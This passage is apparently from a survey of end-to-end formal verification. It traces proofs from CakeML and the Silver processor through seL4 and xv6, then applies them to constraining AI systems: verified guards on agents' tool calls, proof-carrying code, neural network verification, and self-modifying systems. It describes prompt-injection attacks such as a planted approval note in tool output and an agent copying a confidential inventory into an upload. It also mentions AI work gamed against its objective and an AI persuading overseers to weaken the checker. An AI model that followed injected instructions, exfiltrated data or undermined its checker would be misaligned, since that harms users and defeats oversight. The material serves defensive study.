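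To reach machine code, the proof assistant HOL4 ran the compiler on *P* by logical steps, as it did when CakeML compiled itself, and produced a list of bytes *m*. Combined with the compiler's correctness theorem, this replaces the assumption that the compiler translated *P* correctly. The result has the form

Installed(*m*, *x*, *s*) ⇒ *m*, started in state *s*, prints a *y* with *W*(*x*, *y*) or stops early for lack of memory.

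The installed condition places many requirements on the starting state. The code and data of *m* must be in memory where certain registers say they are, without overlapping, and the processor must be about to run the first instruction. Various addresses must be aligned, meaning they are multiples of the machine's word size. Finally, every system call, which a program makes to read input or print output, must behave as CakeML expects. CakeML's own theorems had assumed the installed condition without proving it. On an ordinary operating system, nobody can prove the requirement about system calls, because nobody has verified the code that carries them out.

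Silver has no operating system, so Lööw and colleagues wrote the system calls in machine code and placed them in memory beside the program. The whole input is also in memory from the start, so "read" only has to copy part of it. So far, the model had treated a call to "read" as a single step to the state a correct call would leave. In that state, the requested bytes are in an array shared with the program, the program's private memory is unchanged, and the processor is at the instruction after the call. Lööw and colleagues proved that each call's instructions, run under the same rules as the program's own, lead to the state the model had assumed for that call. They also proved that a few start-up instructions set the registers correctly. These proofs let them replace Installed with a simpler condition, Loaded(*m*, *x*), which requires only that the right bytes are in memory when the machine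 starts.

The theorem is still about Silver's instruction set. The developers would have had to assume that a commercial chip's circuit follows its instruction set, but for Silver they refined the instruction set by hand into a description of a circuit. They then proved that for every *k* there is an *n* such that the circuit's registers and memory after *n* clock ticks match the state after *k* instructions. A tool translated the description into Verilog and generated a proof that the Verilog behaves the same way, according to a formal model of that language.

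That theorem covers only the ticks at which the circuit and the instruction set match. Between those ticks, the circuit may be waiting for memory, and the theorem does not restrict what the circuit does. To conclude that a machine that has finished stays finished, Lööw and colleagues had to prove separately that nothing visible changes at any tick after the program ends.

The final theorem assumes that *x* is at most about 5 MB long, that Loaded(*m*, *x*) holds, and that the memory and other devices attached to the circuit respond as modelled. Then there is a *y* with *W*(*x*, *y*), and a tick *t*<sub>0</sub> from which onwards

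halted ∧ printed ⪯ *y* ∧ (exit code = 0 ⇒ printed = *y*).

The symbol ⪯ means "is an initial part of", and an exit code of 0 signals success. To understand this promise, a reader needs to know what *W* and Loaded mean and how the Verilog model works, but not how the compiler works.

Lööw and colleagues ran the program on a circuit board, along with a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself, for which they proved a theorem of the same form.

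### What the joins exposed

When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver satisfies Installed, they found that Installed's requirements about aligned addresses contradicted one another. No starting state could satisfy the condition, so a theorem of the form "if Installed, then the program behaves correctly" was true of any program. The mistake was easy to fix, but it had been part of the CakeML compiler's published top-level theorem and was not specific to Silver. The proof checker had correctly accepted the theorem, and the contradiction was found only when someone tried to satisfy the assumption on an actual machine.

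A second fault appeared when programs first ran on the board. The memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong, so the checks that the compiler adds to the start of each program failed and stopped it. The theorem allowed this because CakeML's developers had counted a failed start-up check as running out of memory, and a program that runs out of memory may stop after printing only an initial part of the correct output, even an empty one. In the repaired version, a failed check makes the program fall back on valid default settings.

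The theorem still permits a program to run out of memory later, so a machine that did so on every input would satisfy it. Testing therefore remains useful after such a proof, at least to confirm that the machine can run programs without exhausting its memory.

### Speed and the trusted base

Silver takes a few seconds to run the sorting program on a file of 1,000 lines, and around four hours to compile a one-line program. A modern Intel processor does the same compilation in two to three seconds, so Silver is roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times slower, partly because it finishes each instruction before starting the next. The theorem also covers only a single program that has the machine to itself and receives all its input in advance.

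Because the middle layers all have proofs, only the two ends are left to trust. At the top, these are the specification and HOL4. At the bottom are:

- the formal model of Verilog, and the code that prints the proved circuit as Verilog text;
- Vivado, the commercial software that synthesises the circuit, which means turning the text into a configuration for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration;
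- the FPGA, the memory module, and some unproved Verilog that connects them;
- a Python script that loads the program and its input into memory and handles requests to print.

The script runs under Linux on an Arm processor on the same board. If it loads the wrong bytes, Loaded is false and the theorem does not apply, so the result still depends on an operating system with millions of unverified lines of code. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and say that simpler loading hardware and a seven-segment display could replace it. The trusted base is still much smaller than before, when running a CakeML program meant trusting an operating system, a model of an Arm or x86 processor, and the manufacturer to have built a chip that matched the model.

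The proof checker that ran on Silver checks proofs in the OpenTheory format. Builders could use a machine like this to check proofs from an untrusted AI system without trusting a compiler or an operating system. They would still have to trust HOL4, which checked the proof about the checker.

### How to read a claim of verification

Lööw and colleagues mention the controversies over an earlier processor, Viper, and conclude that anyone who calls a processor "verified" must state precisely what the proof establishes and how far down it reaches. A reader can check any such claim in four steps:

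1. **Find the top statement.** Read the theorem itself, because "correct" and "secure" can mean almost anything. Note whether it promises that something will happen or only that certain things never will, and look for clauses that excuse failure, such as running out of memory.
2. **Find the bottom layer.** The lowest thing the theorem describes may be source code, machine code or a circuit. Everything below it belongs to the trusted base.
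3. **List the assumptions.** Look for evidence that a real machine can satisfy all of them at once. The best evidence is a proof that a particular machine does.
4. **Identify the checker and its axioms.** An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The standard ones are general mathematical principles, but authors can add others, and adding "this driver is correct" would put the driver back in the trusted base. Rocq and Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. If the authors joined some layers on paper, no checker has examined that join.

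The first two steps are easier if the theorem does not mention the interfaces between the layers. Erbsen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, recommends using interface specifications to prove each side of every join but leaving them out of the final theorem. A mistake in one of those specifications can then make the proof fail but cannot change what the finished theorem means.

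### Earlier stacks and the light bulb

Researchers built verified stacks long before Silver. The CLI stack, described in 1989, combined a verified processor with compilers for a Pascal-like and a Lisp-like language. A manufacturer made chips from the design of a later version of the processor, the FM9001. J Strother Moore, one of the stack's main architects, called its languages "too simple to be of practical use", and programs written in them could not read input or print output. The compilers could not run on the processor they compiled for.

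In the 2000s, the Verisoft project verified VAMP, a much more advanced processor than Silver. VAMP overlaps instructions and can run them out of order, while Silver does neither. But an unverified tool translated VAMP's design into Verilog, so by the second step of the procedure, Verisoft's hardware proof stops at a higher level of the design than Silver's. The project's compiler, for a language similar to a subset of C, had a verified algorithm and a partly verified implementation. The developers verified about 1,500 lines that generate code, but not the parts that parse the source text or handle input and output. They also had no proved way to turn the compiler itself into machine code for VAMP.

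According to Erbsen and colleagues, the few earlier attempts to prove every interface all made the task easier by limiting how programs interact with the outside world, inventing simplified instruction sets and using unrealistic input and output. Silver fits this description because it has its own instruction set and its input is preloaded. Erbsen and colleagues' own system is a light-bulb controller that receives commands through an Ethernet card. Their proof covers the application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor as one mathematical object in Rocq, then called Coq.

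Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues (2020) began the project described in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* with a commercial RISC-V microcontroller and C code compiled by GCC. They then replaced the hardware and the software separately with versions written in Coq, and showed that each worked with the conventional version of the other. The final proof uses only standard axioms. The swaps also provide evidence about the bottom layer that a proof cannot supply. If the developers had misread the RISC-V standard, their processor and compiler might still have worked together, but using either with a conventional counterpart would probably have exposed the error.

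### Later end-to-end proofs

The same research group later verified a server that flips one bit of state in response to network messages authenticated by public-key cryptography. The top theorem in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) is stated only in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic-curve cryptography. The developers used several programming languages and verification tools, but readers need not trust any of these, because Coq checked the combined proof. The theorem covers all the software on the machine and describes both incoming and outgoing packets. Its bottom layer is the machine language, so the processor is again part of the trusted base.

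Silver's theorem describes what a program prints but does not rule out leaks through timing. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) rules them out for hardware security modules, small devices that keep secret keys and use them on request. One of these devices, which signs certificates, has 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, but the specification of what it may reveal takes only 40 lines.

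Ordinary refinement can introduce leaks, as in the earlier example of the secret bit, so Athalye and colleagues instead require that there be an emulator that reproduces the device's output on every wire at every clock tick. The emulator receives the same input signals as the device and can query the specification, but it has no access to the secrets. If such an emulator exists, the wires reveal nothing beyond the specified answers, even through signal timing. Athalye and colleagues proved that this relation is transitive, so if it holds between each layer and the next, it also holds between the top and the bottom.

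The fourth step of the procedure reveals a weakness. Different tools checked the proofs about different layers, and an argument on paper connects those proofs to the theorem about transitivity. The developers also have to trust a model of how a well-behaved client communicates with the device. The theorem does not cover attacks that measure the device's power use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation.

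Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about xv6, the small operating system from the section on processors, has an unusually readable top-level statement. If a user types "echo hello world" at the console, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The theorem also covers several other commands and requires certain files to survive a power cut. It is about the bytes of the compiled system, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. But it only restricts what the system may print, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 in an emulator.

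The systems compare as follows:

| System | Lowest layer in the proof | Input and output |
|---|---|---|
| CLI stack | circuit design | none in its languages |
| Verisoft | circuit design, before translation to Verilog | through embedded assembly code |
| Silver | Verilog circuit | preloaded text in, text out |
| Light-bulb controller | RISC-V processor design | network commands in, bulb control out |
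| Cryptographic server | RISC-V machine code | network packets in and out |
| Security modules | Verilog circuit | signals on wires, tick by tick |
| xv6 | RISC-V instruction set and device models | console and disk |

### The four constraints

No system in the table meets all of Omohundro's constraints, but several meet one of them in part.

**Shutting down.** The word-count theorem shows that the machine eventually halts and stays halted. It involves no stop signal, and it gives no time limit because the circuit theorem shows only that some number of ticks is enough. The light-bulb controller is now closer to what builders need, because *Foundational Verification of Running-Time Bounds for Interactive Programs* (Tockman, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended its proof with a bound on the time between the arrival of a network packet and the switching of the attached device. If that device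 were a relay in another machine's power supply, the controller would be a stop switch with a proved response time. The theorem is about machine code, so the builders would also need a limit on how long the processor takes to execute each instruction. The switch would still work only if the packet arrived.

**Resources.** The proof about the cryptographic server is the clearest case in the table because it includes fixed bounds on the server's memory use. But it covers only one program, whereas the earlier seL4 partition limits any program placed inside it. The xv6 theorem covers arbitrary user programs, and one of its corollaries is that they cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. However, it allows the kernel to run out of memory, so it does not establish a quota.

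**Specified hardware.** None of these theorems prevents someone from copying the program to another machine, but the certificate-signing device supplies part of what attestation needs. Its specification has no command that returns the signing key, and the proof shows that the circuit's digital outputs reveal no more than the specification allows. Builders would still have to add measured start-up and trust the manufacturer not to keep a copy of the key.

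**Self-modification.** A machine that runs a single fixed program, such as the word counter, meets this constraint only trivially. In xv6, a user can type a command that overwrites the stored shell, the program that reads commands. The kernel's invariants still hold afterwards, but the theorem no longer restricts what the console prints, even after a restart. The system also has a sandbox for unverified programs, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that a program inside it can change only files already open to it when it starts. The program may print anything until the power goes off, but the theorem again fully specifies the next start. The sandbox protects only the stored copies of programs, because a program can still rewrite its own code in memory while it runs.

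## Constraining a learned model and the programs it writes

The xv6 sandbox and the seL4 partition both limit programs that nobody has verified. Builders of AI systems need such limits because they cannot tell what a learned model, such as a neural network, will do by reading its code. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training.

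### Proofs that hold for every output

On the toy machine, a store to address *a* writes to cell 64 + (*a* mod 64), so the proof that cells outside 64–127 never change holds for every *a*. The proof needs no change if a neural network chooses *a*, even if an attacker trained the network.

Builders can use the same idea in a guard, a small proved program that lets an output of the learned model take effect only if it passes a check. Let *I* be the invariant, *s* the current state, *y* the model's output, and next(*s*, *y*) the state after the guard has dealt with *y*. The builders prove that

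for all *s* and all *y*, *I*(*s*) ⇒ *I*(next(*s*, *y*)).

The network does not appear in this formula. Any output it computes is a value of *y*, so the theorem covers that output, and the builders can retrain or replace the network without a new proof.

Suppose a model buys things from a budget of 100 units, and *b* is the amount it has spent. The guard allows a purchase of *p* units if *b* + *p* ≤ 100, and then adds *p* to *b*. If *b* is 60 and the model outputs −500, the purchase passes the check and changes *b* to −440, so the model can then spend another 540 units. Tests with sensible purchases would probably miss this. Trying to prove the invariant 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 100 would reveal it, because the proof has to cover every *p* and fails because *p* can be negative. The guard must also require *p* ≥ 0 and refuse anything that is not a number.

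Constraints on memory, devices, running time and shutdown can all take this form. For running time and shutdown, a guard that checks the clock only after the model's next output will wait forever if the model never produces one. The proof has to rely on something the model cannot delay, such as the toy machine's counter or the time slots that seL4 reserves for a supervisor.

### Verified guards for AI agents

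AI agents act through tool calls, structured requests such as "refund order 512 to this card". A guard between the agent and its tools can allow or block each call. AWS has sold such a guard since March 2026. It works outside the agent's own code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and blocks every call that no policy allows. Customers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language with a formal specification, or in English, which AWS's software converts to Cedar. Cedar's developers validate the compiled program that enforces the policies by differential testing, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether*. They run the program and the specification on the same inputs and compare the results, which links the two less strongly than a refinement proof would.

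Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved their guard's decision procedure correct in Lean. A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The theorem states that, for every policy and every situation, the guard allows a call only if

- at least one permit applies;
- every applicable requirement holds;
- no prohibition applies;
- no rule runs into missing or malformed data.

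The last condition matters for rules that contain the word "not". If an order's shipping status is missing, a poorly written program might treat the order as not shipped and allow a cancellation.

The guard treats the model's call as untrusted data and takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events. A planted note in a tool's output saying that the customer has approved an exchange has no effect, because the guard requires a recorded confirmation of that exact exchange. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written company policies into similar guards, which also exclude the model's own claims.

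Sankar and colleagues tested five models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. Without the guard, the models made at least 33 calls that changed data in ways the formal policy forbids, and with it they made none. The theorem already implies this result, so the experiment mainly tested whether the assumptions around it held. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, provided it reported which rule they had broken. In a second test, against attackers who gave the agent malicious instructions directly, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test had permission only to read data, so their success at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

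Sistla and colleagues check an agent's shell commands by running each one on a disposable copy of the file system rather than predicting what it will do. They record the requests the command makes to the operating system and infer from them a list of simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of these actions, they apply the changes to the real files.

The guard also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. In one example, the guard lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. The guard blocks the second upload because the copy changed the report's label to "sensitive". It would still block the upload if the agent had copied the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy carries the label with it. On two benchmarks, the guard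 blocked every attack whose actions the tracing could observe, and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs.

Both proofs cover the guard's decisions but not how it gets the facts behind them. Sankar and colleagues assume that their software reports the database faithfully and that no call bypasses the guard. In their experiments, another language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. Sistla and colleagues trust the operating system, the tracing software and the step that turns system requests into actions, which they tested with random inputs. Running such a guard on a verified kernel would remove some of what has to be trusted, but not the translation from raw events to facts.

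The policies are also part of the trusted base. An AI tool drafted the 45 rules in the customer-service policies, and people corrected them. If any rules are wrong, a guard with no judgment of its own "will execute these defects exactly as written", as *NOMOS* puts it.

### Harm through permitted outputs

Let *A* be the set of outputs that a guard allows in some situation. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the model might produce any member of *A*. The builders can therefore guarantee only what is true of every member. If *A* contains all English sentences of up to 2,000 characters, it contains lies, insults and bad medical advice, so the builders cannot guarantee that the model will avoid them.

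The results of Sankar and colleagues show the size of this gap. Their guard checks tool calls but not the text of replies. In customer service and travel, attacks meant to put harmful content in the reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it. Some attacks on medical agents, such as getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, can also succeed through the reply alone.

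Builders could make *A* smaller, but a guard that allowed only true sentences would need a formal definition of truth about the world and a way to check each sentence against it. A permitted tool call can also do harm. For example, if a guard restricts payments to approved suppliers, the model can still pay one of them for goods that never arrived. The builders can add a rule that requires a delivery record, but only if somebody thinks of it.

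### Proofs about the network itself

To guarantee more than this, builders have to prove something about the model's weights. For example, suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, two hidden units *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>. We want to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1.

If we bound each unit separately, both lie between 0 and 1, so *y* ≤ 2. This bound is too weak because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which no *x* can cause. So we split the range of *x* at 0. When *x* ≥ 0, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *y* ≤ 1. When *x* ≤ 0, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *y* ≤ 1, which completes the proof. The best current tools also compute bounds layer by layer and, where the bounds are too loose, split into cases, but splitting on *n* units can produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases.

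Developers compare these tools in a yearly competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

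The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 problems, and many of the others are far smaller. One set of problems uses two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same design as language models. Each has about 70,000 parameters and classifies only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to prove is that the label stays the same if every colour value in an image changes by at most 1/255. In other sets, the task is to determine whether a simple controller keeps a system within limits over a range of states, and the networks have a few thousand parameters.

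Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one of the competition's examples, a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove only 35% of them both correct and stable. Even for networks trained this way, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs timed out after 1,000 seconds.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one established tool, 58 from another and 1 from the winner. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had no wrong answers on the list. Ladner and colleagues would like future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users could then rely on a tool built this way without trusting the assistant or the competition's sample of problems. Many tools also calculate as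 if the network used exact real numbers, although the hardware rounds, so a result close to a limit may not hold on the machine.

For language models, the results cover only small parts or very small models. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies attention, the operation these models use to combine information from different words. It proves that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard when all the inputs can vary, even with two words, so no known method is fast on every instance. It then computes guaranteed bounds for individual attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Each bound limits how much one head's contribution can change when its inputs change slightly, but does not limit the text that the whole model writes.

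Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a whole model, a small transformer trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Their proofs were shorter and their bounds tighter when they better understood how the model worked. The parts they could not explain produced small errors that added up, and they expect this to be a main obstacle for larger models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that formal methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

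Faster tools would not supply the missing specifications. "The label does not change" is easy to write as a formula, but a model can satisfy it by giving the same wrong label everywhere in the range. Nobody has written "the model does not deceive its user" as a formula that a tool could try to prove.

### Programs that arrive with their proofs

When a model writes a program, people may want to run that program many times and on other machines. A guard could check every step of every run, but this takes time, and the guard has to go wherever the program goes. With proof-carrying code, the host instead checks the program once, before running it. Necula (1996) proposed the method for operating-system kernels that load code from untrusted applications. It works as follows:

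1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may store data only in cells 64–127.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. From the program's instructions, the host works out the formula that the proof has to establish, and a proof checker decides whether the proof establishes it.
4. If it does, the host runs the program without further checks.

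Suppose the program stores a value in cell 64 + (*i* mod 64), where *i* comes from its input. The formula is 64 ≤ 64 + (*i* mod 64) ≤ 127 for every *i*, which is easy to prove. If someone changes the program on its way to the host so that it uses *i* mod 128, the formula changes too and is false for *i* = 100, which gives cell 164. No valid proof exists, so the host rejects the program. If the changed program uses *i* mod 32 instead, it is still safe, but the old proof may no longer fit. The host therefore does not need to know who wrote the program. Necula's later paper *Proof-Carrying Code* stresses that the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

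Early users tried the method on short network packet filters, and writing the proofs was a serious obstacle to wider use. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, as OSS-Verify's long machine-written proofs show. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) has AI agents write all the code and proofs, including the proofs that its checkers are correct, and assumes that any of this work may be wrong or written to game the objective. It still relies on an established proof kernel, some compilers and file readers, and the people who review the specifications. Its checkers may reject a correct answer, but this only wastes work.

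A host may also want to check an action that depends on private data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a short certificate to an action to show that the action meets an agreed condition. The host can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing the private data.

### Hardware that demands a proof

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to hardware. Powerful hardware, such as the GPUs in data centres, would be unable to run any program that lacks a proof of compliance with an agreed specification. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would contain secure hardware that checks a proof or a signature before each action. Tegmark and Omohundro call the rules in such hardware provable contracts. The AI may write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".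 They cite a Metamath proof-checker written in only 300 lines of Python.

The checks would overlap. To release an engineered virus, a terrorist group would need a design program, a data centre, a synthesis machine and perhaps drones, and each would require its own proof. A mistake in one specification would therefore not be enough for the attack to succeed.

Hardware of this kind constrains a neural network only weakly if the proof covers just the program that runs it. A GPU runs a network by multiplying large tables of numbers. A program that does this and stays within its own memory is easy to specify, and a developer could prove it correct once. The same program would then run any network, because it treats the network's weights as data. To exclude dangerous networks, the specification has to cover the weights too, which brings back the problem of proving properties of networks.

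Tegmark and Omohundro saw this difficulty and expected that the powerful systems deployed would generally not be neural networks. Developers would train a network, use other AI systems to work out which algorithm it had learned, and rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code with a proof. They expected no loss of performance because they thought networks have an advantage only during training. The work of Gross and colleagues on finding the largest number is a small step in this direction, but nobody has done anything similar for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro also worried that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, so the method would arrive too late.

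One of their arguments is too strong. They use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This is true for a formal model with finitely many states, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But even the toy machine has far too many states to check, so builders who have failed to find a proof don't know whether their system has a flaw.

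The DNA synthesiser also needs a formula that separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

### Letting a system rewrite itself

Omohundro's limit on self-improvement requires that the constraints survive every change to the program. If a guard outside the program enforces them, builders meet this requirement without extra work, because the theorem already covers any program running in the same seL4 partition, including a new version.

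Other constraints need a proof about each version. For example, an outside guard can stop a program that fails to answer status requests, but it cannot make the program answer them. For such constraints, the builders have to define the set of permitted programs, which the section on writing constraints did not define. They can permit all programs that come with a proof the checker accepts, since running the checker decides whether a program belongs to the set. They cannot use the set of all safe programs, because no procedure can recognise every one.

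Call the checker *K*. It accepts a program *p* only with a proof that *p* has property *Q*, which means that as long as *p* is running,

- the constraint holds;
- the code changes only if *K* has accepted the new program.

The builders prove that the first program has *Q*. If a version has *Q*, the constraint holds while that version runs, and its successor can start only after *K* has accepted a proof that the successor also has *Q*. By induction, the constraint holds in every generation, provided that *K* accepts only true statements and no program can alter *K*.

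Each proof in this scheme covers the behavior of one program. The builders conclude from outside the system that all of a version's descendants will be safe, so no version has to prove this itself.

Today's self-modifying AI systems instead edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high benchmark score does not reliably indicate how much further a version can improve. The two approaches could be combined by using scores to choose which versions to try and *K* to determine which of those may run.

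### Why a checker cannot vouch for its own kind

Suppose the system writes a new checker to replace *K*. As before, *K* should require a proof that every program the new checker accepts has *Q*. Let *T* be the logical system (the axioms and rules) in which *K* accepts proofs. If the new checker also uses *T*, then *T* must prove, for every program *p*, the statement "if *T* proves that *p* has *Q*, then *p* has *Q*".

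Löb's theorem rules this out. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if a system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if *X* is provable, then *X*", it also proves *X*. Let *X* be the false statement that a particular program has *Q*. If *T* could prove the statement about the new checker, it would also prove *X*. When *X* is 0 = 1, the theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

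Write □*X* for "*T* proves *X*". The proof uses three facts: if *T* proves *X*, it also proves □*X*; *T* proves that □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X* together give □*Y*; and *T* proves □*X* → □□*X*. Assume that *T* proves □*X* → *X*.

1. By a technique of Gödel's, there is a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *X*.
2. Because *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → *X*), the first two facts give □*L* → (□□*L* → □*X*).
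3. The third fact gives □*L* → □□*L*, and therefore □*L* → □*X*.
4. With the assumption □*X* → *X*, this becomes □*L* → *X*.
5. But □*L* → *X* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*. It therefore also proves □*L*, and then *X*.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied what this means for AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a series of agents, each of which builds the next only after proving that doing so serves a fixed goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle. An agent cannot prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy, even if the successor is an exact copy. It can prove this for a successor with a weaker logical system, but a chain built this way would become logically weaker with each generation.

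According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like *L*, and offers two other logics that avoid this.

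Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) studied the problem in HOL4, the proof assistant that the developers of CakeML and Silver used. They built a mathematical model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. From it they derived a principle of the form "if *X* is provable, then *X*", where "provable" refers to the inner copy of the logic. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because they added an axiom that the inner copy lacks. Under this axiom, a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which the logic cannot prove by itself.

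The inner copy cannot apply the same principle to a further copy inside it, so one axiom supports only one level of trust. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method with an infinite hierarchy of such axioms, so that each theorem can leave the level unspecified. They intended it for verifying systems that repeatedly replace themselves, including the replacement mechanism. Using it requires accepting the extra axioms as part of the trusted base.

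### Keeping the checker fixed

Builders can avoid the problem by never letting the system change *K*. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions the option of restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The system can still rewrite its planning, its learned models and its methods of finding proofs. Nobody has to trust those methods, because *K* checks the proofs they produce.

People can also study a fixed checker thoroughly. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes a proof kernel of about 400 lines and verifies a detailed model of most of it. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, adds the rules for making definitions and proves that a version of the kernel written in CakeML follows the logic. Löb's theorem limits such results too, so proving the logic sound requires an assumption from outside it. The builders have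 to accept this assumption only once, when they choose *K*.

A system with a fixed logic could still get a faster checker. *K* could accept a replacement if *T* proves that every program the replacement accepts also has a proof in *T*. This is a claim about how a program behaves, like the theorems about compilers, and does not require *T* to prove that *T* is right. The builders already trust *T*, so they can trust the replacement. The system cannot adopt new axioms, which might let it find proofs that *T* does not have.

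If someone finds a bug in *K*, or the constraint turns out to be wrong, people have to stop the machine and install a corrected version. For such cases, Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, for example by a vote. But a group that can correct *K* can also install a checker that accepts everything, so the theorem also depends on those people and on any AI system able to persuade them.

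## Dealing with differences between the model and the physical machine

Every theorem so far describes a model, but the builders need to know what a machine will do. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that proof cannot establish this, and that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program inside a computer is a physical thing, and Fetzer held that only experience can establish what its effects will be.

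He was arguing against C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had claimed that people can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. The earlier memory program is a small counterexample to this, because its text doesn't show that the processor keeps *u* in an 8-bit register.

Ten verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and saying that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. In his answer, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He objected only to people who presented relative verification as absolute. In a later exchange, he insisted that he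 had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

Despite the tone of their debate, both sides accepted that a theorem is about a mathematical model, and neither claimed to have a further theorem showing that the model fits the machine. In his 1989 commentary *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise concluded that they disagreed about how much harm the gap between model and machine does. He argued that the same gap separates all applied mathematics from the world, and that models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work.

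His defence relies on a good model matching the machine "at least in normal circumstances". That is enough for a word processor, but it may not be enough for a program that could benefit from abnormal circumstances.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Few engineers think so, but customers may, especially if a company advertises a chip as proved.

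### A microprocessor sold as proved

Engineers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn worked on the upper levels at Cambridge. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, set out how far the proofs had got:

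| Link | What the verifiers had done |
|---|---|
| Instruction set to "major states", the stages of each instruction | complete formal proof |
| Instruction set to "block model", with its decoder, arithmetic unit and memory | derived the block model's behaviour, but did not finish comparing it with the instruction set |
| Block model to logic gates | simulation, no formal proof |
| Logic gates to chip | no proof possible |

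Even the complete proof establishes less than one might expect, because both of its levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same formula. The proof can therefore be completed without working out what an addition does.

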